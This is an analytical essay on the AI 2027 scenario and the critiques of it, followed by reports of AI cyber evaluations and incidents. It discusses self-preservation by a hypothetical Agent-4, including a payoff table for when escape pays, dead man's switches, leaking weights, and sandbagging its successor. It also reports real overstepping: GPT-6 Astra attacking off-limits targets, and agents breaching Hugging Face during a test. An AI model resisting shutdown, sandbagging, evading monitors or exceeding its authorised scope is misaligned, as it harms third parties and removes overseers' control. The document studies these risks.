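| Situation | $x$ | $f$ | $r$ | Chance of shutdown at which an attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 breaks out alone | 12% | 100% | 0.5 | 94% |
| A hurried company overlooks half of all failed attempts | 12% | 50% | 0.5 | 88% |
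| An outside copy is worth as much as staying | 12% | 100% | 1 | 88% |
| Agent-4 lets outside thieves take its weights | 80% | 100% | 0.5 | 33% |

Two rows of the table correspond to doubts the authors raise in a footnote. A mild penalty for a failed escape lowers $f$. A successor that is hard to align raises $r$ because it makes staying less valuable, and $r$ also rises if outside copies can act without human approval. These changes make little difference to the result if Agent-4 has to break out alone. It would still have to think a shutdown was almost certain before it took the risk.

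The calculation changes if thieves help the AI get a copy of itself out. The committee's 6–4 votes suggest that, before the meeting, the chance of a decision against Agent-4 is roughly even. That is well above 33%, so an AI with a safe and deniable way to get a copy out should use it, and an AI in charge of network security probably has one. The footnote's judgement is therefore reasonable for a trusted AI with no accomplices, but giving Agent-4 the security job makes it less reasonable.

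The authors don't appear to have answered Harms directly. Kokotajlo later accepted much of the objection, however, taking the view that Agent-4 would probably resist a shutdown and might escape.

If Harms is right, OpenBrain can no longer undo the handover by switching Agent-4 off. OpenBrain might not learn this until it tried, because the AI that had set up the dead man's switches would also be responsible for finding them.

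Earlier and clumsier escapes could have a bigger effect on the story, but the critics disagree about how people would react to them. Harms, who doubts that attempted escapes would worry many people, expects less capable agents to be loose on the internet by August 2027, earning money largely by flattering people and begging. Gatlen, a commentator with some background in game theory, also expects weaker models to try to escape, especially DeepCent's, since they would know they were behind. But Gatlen thinks a discovered attempt could split a company, because no chief executive wants the blame for such a security breach. OpenBrain might then reach September with a rule against giving its newest model control of the network, whereas in Harms's version it would hand over the job despite several warnings.

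### Would the agents act as one?

Agent-4's copies monitor OpenBrain's network, test it with attacks and repair it, so the company's safety depends partly on whether one copy would report another. The authors think it wouldn't, because the copies are far more alike than the people in any human organisation.

Some of their other footnotes are in tension with this. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that medium-sized groups of copies, and not only the collective as a whole, try to preserve themselves and gain influence, which sounds like the beginning of factions. The groups do this for the same reasons companies and government departments do, including that a group that doesn't may lose out to others that do.

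The collective also has a long time to change. Agent-4's copies think so fast that they share about a decade of history in two months, while ideas spread and change among them. For Agent-5, six months amount to roughly a century, long enough for institutions to fall and new ideologies to form. Human groups with a common origin often drift apart over such periods. Copies with the same weights have more to hold them together, but the authors don't explain why that would be enough.

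Harms expects trouble of this kind. He imagines "cancerous memes", where something in the material a group of AIs is working on sets off a rebellion, and the AIs then try to jailbreak one another (get each other to ignore their rules). He mentions this as a bottleneck that would slow research, not as a safeguard. Factions would protect OpenBrain only if one were willing to tell people what another was doing, and even factions that disagreed about almost everything could share an interest in not being retrained.

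Kokotajlo later said in an interview that he thinks the number of copies matters little. If up to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds decide almost everything.

Agent-4 and Agent-5 have different weights and goals, so cooperation between them is a separate question. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would be eager to build its replacement. In the scenario, Agent-4 goes from planning Agent-5 to trusting it in about a month. Gatlen gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in that time, and a 21.3% chance of believing that it has. Without that belief, Agent-4 would face the same problem people have with Agent-4, which is not being confident that the system is aligned with them.

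Gatlen therefore expects it to sandbag. It might write code only a little better than Agent-3's, which would still be better than anything else available. It might also become an enthusiastic critic of Agent-5, letting a predictable flaw into the new model so that it could expose the flaw and propose research to fix it. Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of three months or more at 58.2% if Agent-4 isn't satisfied. Combined with the earlier figure, this gives

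$$(1 - 0.213) \times 0.582 \approx 0.46$$

or about 46% overall. Gatlen calls all these numbers intuitions, so the decimal places mean nothing.

The authors don't appear to have replied to Gatlen, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes already partly answer the objection. Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human, thinks faster, and has thousands of copies to work on the problem. It can also try designs that people can't, such as building literal copies of itself into Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later instead of trying to write down everything it values.

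A single goal is easier to state than a whole set of values, but Agent-4 still has to make sure that Agent-5 has it. Designers who embed copies of themselves in a more capable system also have to trust that the system will keep listening to those copies. So the notes weaken Gatlen's objection without removing it. Competition weakens it further, because Gatlen agrees that a more capable rival would force Agent-4 to go ahead whether or not it felt ready. In the story, DeepCent is only two months behind, so a three-month delay would be too long.

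A reluctant Agent-4 would keep the security job for longer, giving people more time to examine it. As Agent-5's supervisor, it would also have a selfish reason to look hard for faults, which Agent-3 lacked when it supervised Agent-4. However, every real fault Agent-4 reported would make people trust it more, and they might then give it further powers.

Gatlen also doubts that AIs from rival companies could make the kind of deal that produces Consensus-1 in the race ending, because the weaker AI couldn't check that the stronger one was designing the new model honestly. Combining their values might also be impractical. Gatlen gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year just to extract and transplant its own values accurately.

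To show how hard agreement would be, Gatlen describes a simpler bargain. In this example, open conflict has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of ending in a win for Agent-5, and a 10% chance of ending in a win for DeepCent's AI. The two could instead draw lots, with an 80% chance that DeepCent's AI is deleted and a 20% chance that Agent-5 is. This would double each AI's chance of survival. But nobody stronger than both exists to carry out the deletion, and the loser would have every reason to cheat.

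Harms sides with the authors here and thinks superintelligences could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly. If Gatlen is right, each AI keeps its own clusters and still needs human allies, so people might still be able to use one AI against the other. By then, though, Agent-5 already controls OpenBrain's computing power, so this objection affects how the takeover ends more than how it begins.

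### Who keeps up with the leading AI?

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, leaves aside whether superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He argues that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though its timeline includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest should be able to equip ordinary buildings with sensors and air filters. Much of his essay concerns biological weapons, but he makes a similar case about computers.

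He expects cybersecurity to end up strongly favouring defenders. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder will find many bugs. Once everyone has such tools, developers can use them to find and fix bugs in each new version of a program before releasing it. Attackers will then be searching code that an equally good tool has already checked. He adds that programmers are getting better at isolating the parts of a system that have to be trustworthy, which leaves less code to check.

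Buterin admits that some bugs will survive. People's intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification and still not do what its owners wanted, and developers will tolerate bugs in software that isn't critical. But he thinks neither exception applies to flaws that would let an attacker take root control of something that keeps people alive. If a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence is less powerful than the authors imagine.

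His evidence for the trend is thin, consisting of a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very capable people in the field. But the authors partly agree with him about the outcome, since Dean also expects that during 2028 the cyberwar will approach a limit that favours defenders. They disagree more about what happens before then and who the defenders are.

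Agent-4 is the best bug finder inside OpenBrain. Running it on every new version of the security software would help against China but not against Agent-4 itself, which could choose not to report bugs it wanted to keep. Buterin's equilibrium needs a second bug finder that is about as good as Agent-4 and isn't on its side.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, might offer a way around this. A small, simple program can check the proof, so people would have to trust only the checker and the specification, not the AI that wrote the proof. A rule such as "no job starts without two human approvals" is fairly easy to specify, unlike "report anything suspicious", so the method suits access controls much better than it suits Agent-4's work of watching the network.

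Buterin also warns that a powerful AI could easily subvert centralised defences and use them to attack. He is referring to systems such as national surveillance, but OpenBrain's network has the same weakness because a single model defends all of it.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and wrote more than a dozen comments beneath it. Shanzson, a forum user who had followed the discussion, writes in the alternative scenario *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* that Kokotajlo agreed slower progress would leave time for more defensive technology. He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of events.

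A later date would change the handover, because several more years would give companies time to rebuild their most important systems from verified parts before any AI became a superhuman hacker. They would then have less need for an AI guard, and the AI would have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Buterin expects slower progress than the authors do, and says his arguments get stronger the longer it takes.

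Another commenter replied that in the race ending, AIs create all the defensive technology, and the best AIs are colluding. They could fail to invent a defence that would hinder them, or produce a poor version of it. The commenter concluded that Buterin's argument requires a world with many more independent AIs than AI 2027 contains.

Gatlen thinks one company is less likely to pull far ahead in the real world, because rivals can study the leader's released models and hire its staff, and the leader can't quickly find more top researchers than they have. Gatlen also argues that Google, Meta and Elon Musk have too much political influence for the government to favour a single company easily. Gatlen quotes Scott Alexander's reply that progress will be so fast that a small lead in time becomes a big gap in ability. When AI makes research 50 times as fast, as Agent-4 does in September 2027, a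 company one month behind is missing 50 months of ordinary progress, or about four years.

But by the same arithmetic, DeepCent's two-month lag amounts to more than eight years, and Gatlen finds it inconsistent that the story still treats the company as a serious rival. Theft explains how DeepCent got close in February, but not how it is still close in the autumn. But a company two months behind would also be improving very quickly by then, so the eight-year figure overstates how weak it is, and the same is true for American companies.

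The AI Futures Project has since published the scenario in which three American companies lead. It came out of a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it. In this scenario, officials can test Agent-4 with a model from another company, which OpenBrain lacks in the original. That model is close to Buterin's second bug finder, but people in the story find its results ambiguous.

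In the race ending, Agent-5 also gains control because people willingly give it powers, which better software can't prevent. Buterin proposes that people have their own AIs, loyal to them, to help them recognise manipulation. He concedes that supplying a whole population in time would be very hard, but says it would be easier to supply the officials and programmers who make the important decisions. Such advisers would help the Oversight Committee more than any software patch, but its members would need to get them from outside OpenBrain.

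### How secure is OpenBrain?

In AI 2027, China steals one model, and OpenBrain then improves its security enough to prevent a second theft. Harms expects real companies to have worse security. He thinks they will put less effort into security in 2026, because anyone who wants a model like Agent-1 can wait a few months and download a comparable one for free. He also expects every major Western lab to have several spies in 2027. He doubts that any lab will keep its best work inside a small, secret group, because people in Silicon Valley love to talk about their successes.

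Kokotajlo says security experts at the major real-world labs tell him China has probably already penetrated those labs and could take whatever it really wanted. The measures that might stop this would slow the companies down.

Soon after publication, a reader objected that China would surely steal weights more than once or twice. The reader also mentioned distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers another model gives to customers, without needing that model's weights.

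One of the scenario's authors agreed that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and said the decision to include only one theft had been a toss-up. The scenario left out a second theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make it slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind, so another stolen model would gain it little for the effort.

A researcher who commented on a draft found it only vaguely plausible that OpenBrain could reach the highest security level by December, even with so much AI labour. He guessed that China would have stolen at least what Agent-3 or Agent-4 had learned in reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model improves through trial and reward), and probably the full weights. He had lost some confidence in limits on outgoing data because companies were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement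 learning, and thieves might be able to compress a model more than he had thought. He also noted that only three main models exist before December, so even two thefts would give China most of them.

His point about size matters because OpenBrain's defence is a matter of speed. Agent-3's weights fill about 10 terabytes, and the authors say a thief would need more than three months to remove them. That corresponds to

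$$\frac{10^{13} \text{ bytes}}{90 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1.3 \text{ megabytes per second}$$

At the same rate, one terabyte would take nine days, and a file of 100 gigabytes would take less than a day. If the valuable part of a model were that small, the limit would barely delay a thief. OpenBrain could lower the limit further, but only by restricting the fast links that its data centres need for training.

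The author's argument that China would gain little is also weaker than it looks, because a lot of research can happen in two months when it runs 50 times as fast. Gatlen, borrowing an idea from Harms, thinks China would be wise to save its spies for something like Agent-4 or Agent-5 rather than use them on early models.

A theft of Agent-4 would change the handover more than a second theft of an older model would. OpenBrain's leaders would have to ask whether Agent-4, which runs their security, had failed to stop the thieves or had let them in, and either answer would be a reason to remove it from that role. But shutting it down at OpenBrain would no longer eliminate it, because copies would be running in China. DeepCent's engineers would then face the same choice about how much of their own network to let it run.

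Harms instead questions an earlier event, doubting that China would use up spies to steal Agent-2's weights when it could have them take research ideas. Without that theft, OpenBrain has less to fear and no obvious moment at which it decides to put the best available hacker, an AI, in charge of its security. But with weak security and agents already trying to escape, a model like Agent-4 might still take over servers that nobody had asked it to protect.

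The author who called the single theft a toss-up thought another assumption deserved more attention. AI 2027 assumes that American and Chinese sabotage roughly cancel out. If attackers had the advantage, each side might keep damaging the other's project, slowing both considerably. OpenBrain would then want Agent-4's help with defence even more, but its safety team would have more time to work out whether to accept it.

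## What tests show about AI attack, defence and monitoring

Several of these disputes depend on how well AI models can attack and defend a network, which researchers have begun to measure. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that often tests new models before release. Its results on attack are roughly in line with Dean's forecast for 2026. There is far less evidence about defence, which is the job OpenBrain gives Agent-4.

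### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to a small company's network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final goal as removing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the chain.

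In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the chain, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

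AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them by luck about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real improvement.

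Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A real intruder has to avoid notice at every step. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of discovery (an invented figure), the intruder would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$).

### Ahead of the forecast or behind it

Dean expected the best internal model to have a hacking horizon of five hours by December 2026. He measures this in the working time of a five-person team, so five hours is about 25 person-hours, slightly more than AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. By May, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts, so at first sight it was close to Dean's December level seven months early.

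The comparison is rough, partly because a hacking horizon covers a broad mix of tasks, while The Last Ones is one network and the 20 hours are an estimate. Dean also has top professionals in mind and requires the AI to cost no more than they do. And five people wouldn't necessarily finish in a fifth of the time, since some steps depend on others.

The biggest adjustment is for solvability. AISI deliberately placed a route through the network, and Dean divides solution times by five when a solution is sure to exist. Doing the same here gives

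$$\frac{20 \text{ hours}}{5 \text{ people}} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.8 \text{ hours}$$

or 48 minutes, almost exactly the 50 minutes Dean forecast for December 2025. The same test result therefore puts AI about seven months ahead of his schedule or five months behind it, depending on whether one makes this adjustment.

Growth rates are easier to compare than levels. AISI maintains a separate set of shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long a task each model can complete with 80% reliability. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do this with tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

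Dean's hacking horizons imply the following doubling times, which are calculations from his table and not figures he gives.

| Period | Hacking horizon at OpenBrain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 10 to 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2025 to December 2026 | 50 minutes to 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| December 2026 to April 2027 | 5 to 24 hours | 1.8 months |
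| April to August 2027 | 24 to 400 hours | 1.0 month |
| August to December 2027 | 400 to 200,000 hours | 0.4 months |

The match for the first two years is very close. It may look slightly closer than it is, because AISI uses a stricter standard of reliability and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. But AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research nonprofit. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

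Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, because its tasks had become too easy to measure them properly. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The forecast of an AI seizing its own servers depends mostly on the lower rows of the table. If the horizon is five hours in December 2026 and keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it would need about 9.2 doublings, or 43 months, to reach the 3,000 hours that Dean took from his poll. That would be in the middle of 2030. To reach 3,000 hours by October 2027, the horizon would have to double about once a month. The tests support the pace that Dean assumed up to 2026, but they can't confirm the acceleration he expects from automated research in 2027.

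### What would count as a correct Cybench forecast

Dean forecast that OpenBrain's best model would solve 80% of the Cybench competition problems by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026, up from 40% in December 2024. The forecasts allow the model up to ten submissions per problem, tell it each time whether its answer is right, and require its computing to cost no more than human labour would. They cover the company's best internal model, which may be ahead of anything the public has seen.

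Published scores need some adjustment before they can be compared with these numbers. A model that solves a certain problem on 30% of its tries will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 97% of the time, so a model's score from single attempts can be far below its score on Dean's measure. Even a public model with a perfect score might fail the cost condition if its computing bill was high.

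AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level problems before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time a year later. This indirectly makes Dean's two Cybench forecasts look reasonable, though AISI's problems are similar to Cybench's rather than the same, and AISI doesn't apply his cost condition. Even a perfect Cybench forecast would be little evidence about 2027, because Dean expected the benchmark to be too easy for models by then.

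### A harder network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much tougher range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI didn't deliberately build a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its separate zones for corporate, management and research computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

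The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone. They received this objective and no further guidance.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run.

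Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence, well above the 50% that a hacking horizon requires. The cost condition is also easy to meet. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour per person, $168 would pay Dean's five-person team for 13 minutes. But placing the result on Dean's scale requires knowing how long that team would need to break into Zero Energy, which we can't work out from the models' running times.

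Zero Energy is a better guide to real attacks than The Last Ones because it has no planted route. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they were attacking, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Agent-4 would need this kind of ability to find flaws in its own servers.

The test was easier than a real attack in other ways. Nobody was watching the network, and no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though the models had no login credentials. AISI also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

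Some of these limits may have made the test harder than a real attack. Real networks usually have neglected old machines that help an intruder, and Zero Energy had none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

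Dean's poll asked about an SL4 data centre. Zero Energy had no one defending it, so it can't show how an AI would do against such a place, but it weakens any confidence that careful configuration alone would keep a model out. Buterin's more hopeful argument still stands, because he expects defenders to have AI tools as good as the attackers', and nobody was using such tools to defend this network.

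OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber ability is close to what Zero Energy tests. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Researchers have measured AI's ability to find weaknesses better than its ability to do Agent-4's other security tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on this test.

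| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are probably an imperfect guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

These figures are good news for defenders if they search first and search often. As an illustration, suppose a network has 20 flaws and a single search finds each one with a 39% chance. An equally capable attacker who searches once, after the defender has searched once and repaired everything found, will almost certainly find something the defender missed:

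$$1 - (1 - 0.61 \times 0.39)^{20} \approx 99.6\%$$

If the defender searches ten times first, each flaw has a 0.7% chance of surviving, and the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. These figures assume that the searches are independent. A model may instead keep missing the same flaws, and the score of zero on the elite challenges suggests that it can't find some flaws however often it searches. A stronger model could still find those, as Agent-4 might find flaws that Agent-3 missed.

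The calculation also assumes that defenders repair every flaw before anyone attacks, which has much weaker support. Irregular's test measures only the discovery of flaws. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* says that finding and exploiting flaws is "a whole lot easier" than patching them, but gives no measurement. A patch has to close the flaw, leave the rest of the system working and reach every affected machine. Even if an AI wrote a correct patch in minutes, a company could remain exposed while people tested and installed it.

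This delay matters because attacks can be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, and the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A company whose staff need two days to approve a patch would be too slow against an attacker that fast. This supports AI 2027's assumption that a company would feel pressure to let an AI patch its network without waiting for people, but it doesn't show that the AI would do the job well.

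OpenBrain would also need to know whether Agent-4 reports every flaw it finds. A company could plant known flaws in a copy of its network and count how many the agent reports. A low count would be a warning, but a high count wouldn't be very reassuring if the agent could recognise the planted flaws, as Agent-4 recognises OpenBrain's traps in the scenario.

An AI guarding a network would have to notice another AI that was trying to stay hidden. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy included such a guard. In April, AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its later ranges. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to act on an alarm.

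### Attacks that nobody asked for

The ranges measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to, but the risk from an AI guard depends just as much on what it does without instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested this before the model's public release. AISI had earlier paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). For the GPT-6 Astra test, other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system.

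AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cyber evaluation. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond the task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did this, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, separate programs that normally block this sort of activity, to see what the model would attempt.

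Vague instructions explain only part of the behaviour. Even when AISI explicitly limited the test to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

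Completing an attack takes both willingness to try and the skill to succeed, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limit on its results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may act more recklessly, or more carefully because it thinks someone is testing it.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI rates it better at staying within its authorised scope. These results and the less favourable ones could both be correct, because ordinary coding work seldom offers a reason to attack anything, while a cyber evaluation rewards breaking in. Agent-4's job at OpenBrain is more like the evaluation, since it includes constantly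 attacking the company's own network.

The safeguards on public models would also be of limited use when an AI runs a lab's security. A lab that wants an AI to test its defences has to let it attack them, so it can't block everything that looks like hacking. The safeguards do protect the public against some malicious users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

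None of this is evidence of an AI like Agent-4, which hides its goals for months and avoids any act that would expose it. GPT-6 Astra overstepped openly, within one task, and often after asking. A company would probably notice such behaviour early, as Harms expects of clumsy escapes. But the test suggests that an AI that isn't scheming can still attack something its operators put off limits.

### Reading the model's reasoning

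GPT-6 Astra reasons in text, so AISI could see that it doubted the automated approval. In some runs the model acknowledged that an action was out of scope, then gave excuses for taking it, such as that it was harmless. OpenBrain has no readable record of this kind for Agent-4, which reasons in neuralese that neither people nor Agent-3 can read.

OpenAI concludes from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that developers need other ways to audit a model's alignment as well as reading its reasoning. Help Net Security reports that AISI is worried that monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model) could become less reliable as models improve.

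### Months of authorised access

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test models in a setting much closer to OpenBrain. The models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and the researchers check whether they sabotage safety research. They also check whether the models can tell an evaluation from real use, because a model that can might behave well only during evaluations. Three of the four models date from before 2026 and the other is a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so all four are several generations older than GPT-6 Astra.

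Even this design gives a model a series of research tasks, not administrative control of the machines. In Zero Energy, a model starts with no credentials and succeeds once it gains administrative control. An AI that guards a real cluster would have much of that control on its first day, so it could skip the hardest part of the test. The more important question is how it would use its permissions over months of routine work, when it knows the network better than its supervisors do and can choose when to act. None of these tests follows an agent with administrative rights over a real cluster for months. At the median length, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs add up to less than eight days.

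## What has happened at AI companies

AI companies run agents on real systems all year, whereas AISI tests models for hours or days on ranges, which are networks that nobody depends on. In 2026 the companies began to publish some of what their agents do. AI 2027 assumes that a company will give agents operational work, that some of them will violate the limits placed on them, and that people who could still stop the agents will hesitate.

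### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude counts as leading, it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. None has reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

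Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. But models that overrate AI's contribution would presumably have done so in February too, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Better checks may follow, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

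About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, a tenth as many as the Agent-4 copies at OpenBrain in the scenario. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second system looks afterwards for patterns that develop more slowly. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

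In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4 in much the same way, and this fails because Agent-3 can't recognise everything it sees. We can't tell from Anthropic's count of blocked actions how many harmful ones its monitor let through.

### Who runs the machines

An AI can lead a research project without controlling the computers it runs on. Companies have disclosed much less about that kind of control.

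The best-documented case is at Google, where AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for the software that assigns jobs to the company's machines. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models write programs and automated tests pick out the best ones. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job, so any idle processor capacity is wasted. The new rule is a short function that scores how well a waiting job fits a machine's remaining processor and memory. In its 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind says the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. For OpenBrain, with the equivalent of 2.5 million chips, the same saving would free up 17,500.

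Google's engineers tried the rule in a simulator on records of past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, and measured the savings again once it was in use. They preferred it to a neural-network solution partly because it is ordinary code that a person can read and debug. AlphaEvolve doesn't go on to decide each day whose job runs, so its role is close to Agent-2's at DeepCent.

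Anthropic has given Claude more autonomy on some maintenance work. The State of AI cites an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which Claude, working on its own, shipped more than 800 fixes and cut an error rate by a factor of a thousand. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. At a hypothetical ten minutes per fix, reviewing them all would have taken her more than three working weeks. A company that wants this speed has a reason to review less, and AI 2027 describes the same pressure.

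None of these examples shows an agent granting accounts, dividing chips between teams or operating power controls. The leading companies haven't disclosed whether agents do any of this internally. Anthropic's index measures research and development as a whole, and the published figures don't separate out security or running clusters.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against misuse and ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

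*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist found during six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

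OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the access that agents gained, inside the company and outside it.

| System | Access gained | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service for supplying software packages | Administrator control | 26 June, and again in July |
| An application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal | Root control of the customer's own container, not of Modal's platform | 9 July |
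| Hugging Face | Agents' own code running on 41 production servers, root control of at least one, administrator-level access to a cluster, and copies of four private code repositories | 11 to 13 July |
| An OpenAI research cluster | Administrator control | 19 July |

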